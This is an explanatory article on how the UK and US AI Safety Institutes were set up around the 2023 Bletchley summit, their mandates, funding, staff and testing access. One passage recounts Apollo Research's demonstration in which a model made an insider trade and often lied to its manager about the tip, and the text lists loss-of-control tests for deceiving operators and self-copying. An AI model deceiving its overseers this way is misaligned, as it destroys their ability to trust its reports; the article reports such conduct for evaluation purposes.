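# The UK and US AI Safety Institutes announced around the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

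## How the Bletchley summit launched two institutes in one week

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and research how to test them well. The two governments announced them around the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The UK institute changed its name in February 2025, and the US institute changed its name in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026.

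In 2023 the companies that built the strongest models also did most of the safety testing on them. According to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the top AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers also had no common standard of quality. They could not run some tests themselves, because a serious check on whether a model helps with weapons, for instance, can require knowledge that governments keep secret. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". He also said that they were the only people testing AI for safety, which was slightly overstated. Earlier that year, several developers had agreed to a public evaluation of their systems at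 the DEF CON hacker conference, according to the Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change. The founding paper acknowledges that the term is contested. An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, such as whether it could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, or how easily a user can get past its safeguards (the measures a developer builds in to stop misuse). Testers may put large sets of questions to a model automatically, or have experts probe it for harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. An evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and the UK government did not make release conditional on it. *Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation before the developer releases the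 model. In 2023 neither country had a law requiring companies to hand over unreleased models for testing, so both institutes would depend on *voluntary access*, meaning that developers could choose whether to let them in.

### From 26 October to 2 November

Sunak had sought President Joe Biden's backing for the summit on a visit to Washington in June. On Thursday 26 October, at the Royal Society in London, he promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute". He argued against early regulation on the grounds that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand, and said the state should first build the capacity to examine and test new models. On the same day in Washington, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) announced that Vice President Kamala Harris would give a major speech on AI policy in London on 1 November and attend the summit on 2 November.

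On Monday 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department work the US institute would take on. Two US officials announced the institute on Wednesday 1 November, the summit's opening day. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, told delegates at Bletchley that the US "will create" an institute at NIST, and promised a formal partnership with the British one. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience at the US Embassy in London that she and Biden "have established" it. On Thursday 2 November, the UK formally launched its own institute by converting the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team formed that spring.

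Britain promised an institute six days before the US did, and its institute was the first to operate. It opened with a chair, a budget and a research team already at work, while the US had yet to name a director. The US was first to declare that its institute existed, but only on a strict reading of the verbs in official announcements, which are weak evidence. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), a fact sheet from 1 November, says the administration "is establishing" its institute and calls the British one "planned". When Raimondo later named a director, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* said the US institute "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established".

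### What governments and companies agreed about testing

The UK Government published the summit's best-known product, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on the first day. In it, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their definition of frontier AI was wider than the one above because it also included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers and mentioned building public sector capability, but did not specify who would test which models.

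A smaller group took up that question on 2 November. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair of the session, lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, along with the European Union. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had sent its vice minister of science and technology to the summit and backed the declaration, but the testing statement does not list it as a participant. Sunak called the group "like-minded governments".

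Under the statement, developers remained responsible for devising and conducting safety tests and for finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Governments took responsibility for the overall framework, including standards, and recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". A government could fulfil that role without running the tests itself. The role applied to models developed in a government's own country, which for eight of the ten companies meant the United States, where no testing institute was operating yet. The UK already had testers, but only one of the companies, the American-owned Google DeepMind, was based there. Governments also kept their responsibilities to protect citizens wherever a model is deployed, which gave the UK some basis for testing other countries' models.

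External tests should cover national security, the safety of the population and significant societal harms, both before and after release. Beyond that, nearly every undertaking has a softener attached. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in public testing capacity. They "will plan to collaborate" with one another. They would share results with other countries where a model is to be deployed, if they could do so safely, securely and appropriately, and would develop shared standards "in due course". There is no list of models, no date by which a developer must provide one, and no consequence if an evaluation turns up something alarming. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* described the agreement as non-binding and pointed out that it wasn't clear which models would face testing, or when. (Axios also credited the deal to 27 governments,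 more than twice the real number.)

The firmest commitment was Britain's own. The UK institute's first milestone was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, some of which were due out in 2024.

British officials described all this in stronger terms than the participants had used. In the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the press release that closed the summit, Sunak hailed a "historic agreement", and officials wrote of a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. That is defensible if it means only that governments would also have a role. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* opens with a claim that is harder to reconcile with the testing statement, that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their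 release. The phrase "state-led" appears nowhere in the testing statement, and a few pages later the summary makes a weaker claim, that countries would develop "appropriate state-led evaluation", again depending on their circumstances.

Unlike the statement, the British summary also reports that companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models, and that the UK "welcomed commitments" from them to let its institute test frontier models before deployment. This was probably the most useful result of the two days for the institute, but the evidence for it is the host's report of what the companies agreed to. Seven company executives are quoted in the UK Government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. They welcome the institute and look forward to working with it, but none mentions handing over a model before release.

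Participants knew that they had stopped short of firmer rules. The chair's summary lists ideas for later summits: putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, presuming certain models dangerous until someone proves them safe, and letting governments test early in a training run. At his closing press conference, Sunak conceded that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, though he thought it more important for now to move quickly without laws, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). Three months later, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) returned to milder language. It said that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on testing and that release decisions remained with the developers.

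### Harris's speech and the argument over its timing

Harris used her embassy speech to argue for a broader definition of "AI safety". She granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence, but asked whether it was not also existential for the person affected when a faulty algorithm throws a pensioner off his healthcare plan, an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, or biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. She defined safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole.

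Sunak had promised on 26 October that the British institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, so the contrast between him and Harris is easy to overstate. They differed in emphasis, and more clearly over law. Speaking in London on the first day of Sunak's summit, Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step, warned that without regulation some firms put profit ahead of the public, and asked for legislation. She also offered American domestic policy as a model for the world.

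Some British executives and lawmakers complained that Washington was trying to overshadow Rishi Sunak. MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported in Reuters' *Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI risks* that Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that day, so some delegates might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London firm Builder.ai, said this undermined the summit's core focus. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the US had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of its announcements insensitive (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023).

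Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that the US had told Britain about its planned institute months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with the UK on the event and the policy announcements. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters that a US "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

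That last remark is the most believable, and it suggests how to reconcile the accounts. The officials had reason to play down a dispute, but their account of the institute is plausible, since Raimondo announced it at the summit and welcomed the British one in the same announcement. Their account doesn't explain the embassy events. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the coverage. The governments seem to have coordinated on the institutes while competing for press coverage. If the British official was right about the months of notice, Sunak also promised the "world's first" institute knowing that a second would be announced within days.

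### What the summit added

Much of this would have happened without the summit, which seems mainly to have set the date of the American announcement. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) ties the new body to duties under Biden's executive order, and mentions the summit only to say that the announcement "coincides with" it. American companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July, including red-teaming. In Britain, the government had put £100 million into the Taskforce, and leading companies had pledged it priority access to their models months before the summit.

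The summit put a deadline on the British work. Once Sunak had told other leaders that his institute would be ready for the next generation of models, failure would be visible, especially because South Korea and France had agreed to host follow-up meetings within a year. The approaching summit also gave ministers some leverage over companies. Seven developers published their safety policies on 27 October, and the government later told the UK Parliament that it had used the run-up to encourage them.

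About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit, where the British team demonstrated what current models could do. In one demonstration, built by the safety organisation Apollo Research, a language model managed a stock portfolio for a fictional company. The researchers told it that insider trading was illegal, pressured it with messages about looming bankruptcy, and had a "colleague" pass on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model bought the stock 70 per cent of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked about the tip. The institute later cautioned that the demonstration, which was meant to let ministers see the problem for themselves, was a single staged example and no guide to how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

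It is harder to judge how much access to companies' models the UK gained. Sunak had already boasted on 26 October that AI companies trusted the UK with "privileged access to their models". A week later, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, welcomed their agreement to deepen that access. But officials still treated access as unsettled in the institute's founding paper. The companies had made their pledge to the Taskforce, and the government "will seek" the same for the institute that succeeded it.

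## How the UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into an institute

The Taskforce began with a wider job than testing models. Sunak's government announced it in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and said the money would build "sovereign" national capabilities so that public services could benefit from AI. The New Statesman pointed out that the April press release emphasised safety less than building models to spur economic growth, although Sunak later described the same £100 million as paying for "cutting-edge safety research". The body was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

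On 18 June, ministers named Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He was an investor in the industry he would now examine. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to measures that included giving up personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Although the taskforce was a small unit inside a ministry, he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers also promised him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines.

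The Taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", according to a background note to its first progress report, published on 7 September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was answerable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and the department's ministers answered for it in Parliament. The Taskforce, which Hogarth liked to call a start-up inside government, stood out more for its political backing than for any special legal or financial freedom. Sunak even gave up a senior member of his own office, Ollie Ilott, to be its director.

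The September report also announced the taskforce's new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the first seven members of its advisory board. Hogarth justified the new name by pointing to the risks that more capable models might bring. Three of the members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of Sunak's representatives for the summit. The list included no trade unionist or consumer advocate. In the same week, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, the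 Trades Union Congress started its own AI taskforce to press for laws protecting workers.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by the total years of frontier AI experience on his research team. When he arrived in June, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years of experience. By early September the total had passed 50 years. It reached 150 at the end of October, according to the second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and 168 in January 2024.

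Hogarth considered hiring the hardest part of the job because the government could not match what AI companies paid, but good people joined anyway. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director early in 2024, although a potential recruit had told Hogarth the previous summer that he might never get someone like Irving.

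In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth (2023) announced that the research team's capacity had tripled, citing its total of 150 years of frontier experience. That total rises as much for one veteran with ten years in the field as for five researchers with two years each, though those are very different teams. It also doesn't distinguish full-time staff from people who kept other jobs, as research director Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford. Hogarth's reports didn't define which work counted as frontier experience, so a specialist in training models might count for as much as someone who knew how to test them for help with bioweapons. The bigger problem is that the total measures the staff's experience rather than their work at the taskforce, so it could have tripled without the team testing a single model.

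The count also left out access to models, which the team needed. Leading companies had pledged that access in June. In September, Hogarth wrote that they had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be constrained. At the end of October, he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with the companies since June "to secure" it. That wording suggests that two days before the summit, and more than four months after the pledge, at least some of the promised access was still missing.

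The Taskforce turned to outside organisations for expertise it lacked, and had 11 partners by the end of October. They included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. For the first day of the summit, the researchers and their partners prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Apollo Research, which built the insider-trading demonstration, had been helping the Taskforce with its work on loss of human control. Before the summit, Hogarth predicted that the demonstrations would be the most compelling presentations of frontier AI risk by any government to date. He also described his team as the first of its kind inside a G7 government.

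### The conversion on 2 November 2023

On the second day of the summit, the Taskforce became the institute, and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan published the institute's founding paper, CP 960. It was a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament to set out policy and which does not itself have the force of law.

The institute kept most of what Hogarth had built at the Taskforce. The research team became its core, Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board kept its role. The institute continued the Taskforce's evaluations and safety research and received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a public computing service for AI researchers that would include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for the University of Bristol. Computing power mattered because Hogarth wanted his team to run large experiments on the inner workings of models, and researchers in companies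 had far more of it than those in universities or government. The government said it would soon start looking for a chief executive.

Two of the Taskforce's jobs stayed in the department as policy work: finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), a report in the trade publication Civil Service World, opened with this division. The April announcement had stressed these two jobs, so the Taskforce's original purpose passed to other officials, while the chair, the board and the researchers stayed with the newer safety work. The split had an obvious advantage for a testing body, because its staff would no longer share a unit with colleagues looking for new uses for the technology. However, the institute was still not independent, as it remained a research organisation within the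 same department, under the same ministers.

Ministers presented the new arrangement as lasting. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the chair of a House of Lords committee that the Taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure", and the UK Government's launch press release used the phrase "permanent footing". But the funding was conditional. In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". The paper gave no figure for 2024–25, and the £100 million was an initial investment in the Taskforce, so readers could not work out the institute's annual funding from the paper. The promise was not written into law, so a later government could cut the funding without repealing legislation.

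### What the institute could and could not do

The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of the world from sudden leaps in AI. This is a more modest aim than making AI safe, because a testing body can meet it by finding out what a new model can do and telling ministers in time, even if nobody yet knows how to remove the danger.

The founding paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Early evaluations would cover four areas:

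- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help people do harm, such as assisting with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, large-scale disinformation or the acquisition of weapons.
- Societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation, and effects on mental health and democracy. Testers could study some of these only after release, using data on how people used a system and reports of things going wrong.
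- System safety and security, meaning how well safeguards and security measures hold up. Testers would attack complete systems as a real adversary might, and also examine individual safeguards more closely.
- Loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, or adapting when people try to intervene. The institute might also track how far AI could help to build more powerful AI.

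The institute would do research partly because testing has limits. Evaluators can underestimate a system, for instance by failing to find the method that brings out its full abilities, and the institute would work to narrow that gap. It would also take up safety research that companies and universities were neglecting, and build tools such as secure methods for testing a model with sensitive data. Competition law and worries about intellectual property restricted what information rival developers could share with one another. The government thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between, although any sharing would be voluntary.

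The institute was not a regulator and would not decide what the government regulated. It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. There was a good scientific reason not to certify systems because, as the paper acknowledged, evaluations may not find the limits of what a model can do or show that its safeguards work. For example, if testers fail to make a model help with a bioweapon, someone else might still succeed.

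That argument does not explain why the institute had no right to inspect models, since a government can give inspectors a legal right of entry without asking them to certify anything. The institute lacked this right because Sunak had decided to hold off on legislation, a decision that was hard to reconcile with the government's own case for the institute. Donelan argued that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security, partly because such tests could have legal consequences for private testers. For some of the gravest risks, then, the institute was supposed to be the only possible outside examiner, yet a developer could refuse it access. The government was still seeking the companies' agreement and working on ways for them to act on the risks the tests revealed.

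### The first months of testing

Three months after the launch, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. If the 168 years of experience belonged to those 23 people, they averaged about seven years each. The institute had also doubled its partner network to more than 20 organisations. Shortly before the Seoul summit in May, it had more than 30 researchers.

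Two prominent researchers were leaving. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, had joined in September to help plan the research programme before the summit, so his return to academia after six months looks like the end of a short assignment. Rumman Chowdhury's departure is harder to explain that way, because Hogarth had announced in October that she would develop the work on societal impacts. In February he wrote that they had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", "in part" so that she could concentrate on other projects, but he did not give the other reasons. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over the societal work as research director. The institute lost one research leader sooner than planned, but by then it had Summerfield, Gal and Irving in place.

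The programme was also becoming narrower. Hogarth's testing priorities still had four headings, close to those in the founding paper, but the work on misuse now concentrated on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattacks, and no longer included disinformation. Under societal impacts, he wrote about how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for, and did not mention bias or discrimination. With 23 researchers, the institute could hardly have covered everything in the founding paper, but it had cut back on the everyday harms that Sunak had promised to include alongside the extreme ones.

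The most important claim in the February report was that pre-deployment testing had begun. "At Bletchley, companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released," Hogarth wrote, and the institute was "putting that into practice". That was a generous account of what the companies had agreed to. He said the models came from "leading AI companies" but did not name the companies or the models, or say how much access his researchers had or what they had found.

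The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, published its first technical results shortly before the Seoul summit. They came from tests of publicly available models, which do not require the developer's cooperation, so they did not settle whether developers were honouring the Bletchley promises. The institute may well have been testing unreleased models confidentially at the same time. Companies had commercial reasons to keep such tests private, and the government had security reasons. But this left outsiders with little evidence besides Hogarth's word. This was partly because the arrangement was voluntary. Developers had no duty to disclose that they had refused access, and the institute had reason not to embarrass them because it needed their goodwill to test future models.

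Later evidence of access is stronger. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and could measure change from one generation of models to the next. In early 2024, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10 per cent of the time; by late 2025 the average was 50 per cent. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience. Tracking such changes is close to what the founding paper meant by an early warning system. It is unclear from the total of 30 how many systems the institute saw before release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of working with developers to fix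 weaknesses before systems "are widely used", which is a looser standard than fixing them before release.

### A new name and a new home

The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The founding paper had put both safety and security within the institute's scope, but defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption. Under that definition, the new name would cover only a fraction of the institute's work. The name makes better sense as a reference to national security, and it suited the shift towards weapons and cyberattacks that Hogarth's list had shown a year earlier.

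On 22 July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce inside it to direct overall strategy. It shares a name with Hogarth's taskforce but has a different job, which includes unlocking growth and transforming public services. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, the director of the 2023 Taskforce, would lead the new one.

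The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, as Hogarth's reporting line had done in 2023. It also weakened the separation that the conversion had introduced, because the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector at the same time. The Cabinet Office now has a direct interest in AI adoption going well, and the institute has no legal independence to protect it if a test result is inconvenient. This does not prove that anyone has pressured the testers, and a single department was also responsible for both testing and adoption before July.

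Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up those full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

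The institute had 23 researchers in early 2024. In October 2026, Narayan wrote in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had "over a hundred" technical staff and would take a significant role in shaping technical standards. Later that month the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Without an annual total, this figure doesn't show whether ministers have kept the 2023 promise of steady funding to 2030, but it does show that they still see a need for the institute.

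Its legal position has changed much less. Narayan said in the same speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI. The second was "Lack of statutory powers for model access", and the list also included pre-release safety evidence and a "power to stop". On 30 November, the institute published a letter from its directors to Burnham. The same day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's assessment that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

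## How the US set up its institute inside NIST

The US government had no research team like Hogarth's to convert, so the Biden administration built its institute inside an existing agency, NIST. NIST develops reliable ways to measure things and helps industry agree on technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST officials called the framework their "touchstone" when they met prospective partners that November, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*.

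Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's long history of developing standards. The agency also had staff who worked on measuring AI, and companies were used to dealing with it. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, described its responsibility as "helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products". This was an adviser's role, whereas Sunak had described an outside examiner. NIST's habit of openness suited the institute's work less well. Its officials told the November workshop that "the solution cannot be secret", while the British government was arguing that some of the most serious tests depended on secret knowledge.

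### What the executive order required

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to carry out several tasks through NIST. NIST had to extend its risk framework to generative AI, write guidelines for developers' red-teaming, help provide testing environments, and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department set up an AI safety institute to help with these duties, and NIST (2023) described the institute and its attached consortium of outside organisations as "central" to the work. The order itself did not mention an AI safety institute, which became important when the next president revoked the order.

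A separate part of the order put legal duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Secretary was to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, their red-teaming results, and how they protected their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

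None of these provisions required companies to hand over models for testing, so the institute still depended on voluntary access. Its voluntary work was connected to the reporting duty, though, because developers would eventually have to report the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, reads the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting. Until NIST had written its guidance, however, companies had to report only the results of any tests they had already conducted.

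### The institute's mandate

The White House fact sheet and the Commerce Department press release of 1 November gave the institute six main jobs:

- Write guidelines and best practices for evaluating dangerous capabilities and reducing the risk from them.
- Create benchmarks and other tools for testing models.
- Conduct evaluations itself, including red-teaming.
- Provide testing environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known impacts.
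- Develop standards for authenticating content, so that people could tell what AI had generated.
- Produce technical guidance for regulators considering rules or enforcement on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

The last job linked the institute to regulation more directly than anything in the British founding paper. The institute would not write or enforce rules, but the administration expected agencies with those powers to use its guidance. The mention of discrimination fitted the broad idea of safety in Harris's London speech.

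On paper the two institutes had similar jobs, but they started with very different resources:

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Conversion of the Frontier AI Taskforce | New body to support work under Executive Order 14110 |
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | Decision by ministers, no founding law | Decision by the administration, no founding law |
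| Money | £100 million initial investment in the Taskforce | No budget of its own at launch; up to $10 million from March 2024 |
| Staff at launch | A chair and a working research team | No director until February 2024 |
| Main product | Tests of advanced models, and research into testing | Guidelines, benchmarks and test methods |
| Power over companies | None | None |

### From a consortium to testing agreements

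NIST started with the consortium, inviting organisations on 2 November 2023 to sign cooperative research agreements and contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. More than 200 had joined by February 2024. A group like that is useful for agreeing on methods, and it gave NIST access to specialists it could not afford to hire. It was less useful for testing unreleased models, because no developer would want to share them with 200 other organisations.

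In February, Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi, who coordinated federal AI standards at NIST, as its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board, later became head of AI safety.

In March, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute. Britain's initial investment in the Taskforce had been more than ten times as large. The same month, The Washington Post reported that NIST staff were coping with leaks, black mould and power cuts in ageing buildings.

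In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to their major new models for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. Even so, they were the institute's most important gain so far. They had taken ten months to get, and by then Hogarth had been reporting pre-deployment tests in Britain for half a year.

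### What survived the order's revocation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. That ended both the instruction to collect reports from developers and NIST's list of tasks. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could try to impose similar duties. Kelly left the institute in February.

The institute survived because the order had not created it. NIST could still do research and develop standards under its general powers, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on the reporting duties. But no law protected the institute, so a new Commerce Secretary could reshape it as easily as Raimondo had set it up.

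Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This description of the institute is hard to defend, because it had no power to censor or regulate anybody and its guidelines were voluntary. The closest it had come to either was the 2023 plan to write guidance for regulators, including on discrimination.

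The new mission no longer included that plan or content authentication, although Kelly had made watermarking a focus in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). CAISI would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not list models that could evade human control, a concern in the 2023 order, though "such as" left room for them.

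Lutnick also gave the centre work more closely tied to international competition. It would assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and signs of foreign influence, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. It would also represent the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

Some people who wanted more government testing were relieved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, was more doubtful. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) pointed out that Lutnick wanted CAISI to uphold national security standards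 while promising that standards would not limit innovators. A month later, Carvao described the new name as a move away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness.

Carvao was right that the centre's purpose had changed, but Carson's reading better matched what its testers did next. His concern about authority also turned out to be justified.

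### More agreements, little authority

In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place after being renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI could now test models from five major American developers before release, but still only with their consent. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

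CAISI struggled to keep a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

Good test results did not give the centre much say in decisions either. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which cabinet members and presidential advisers were fighting over. It also found that the safety documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 credited the UK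 institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weaker evidence that CAISI had little influence, since it may have reported problems privately.

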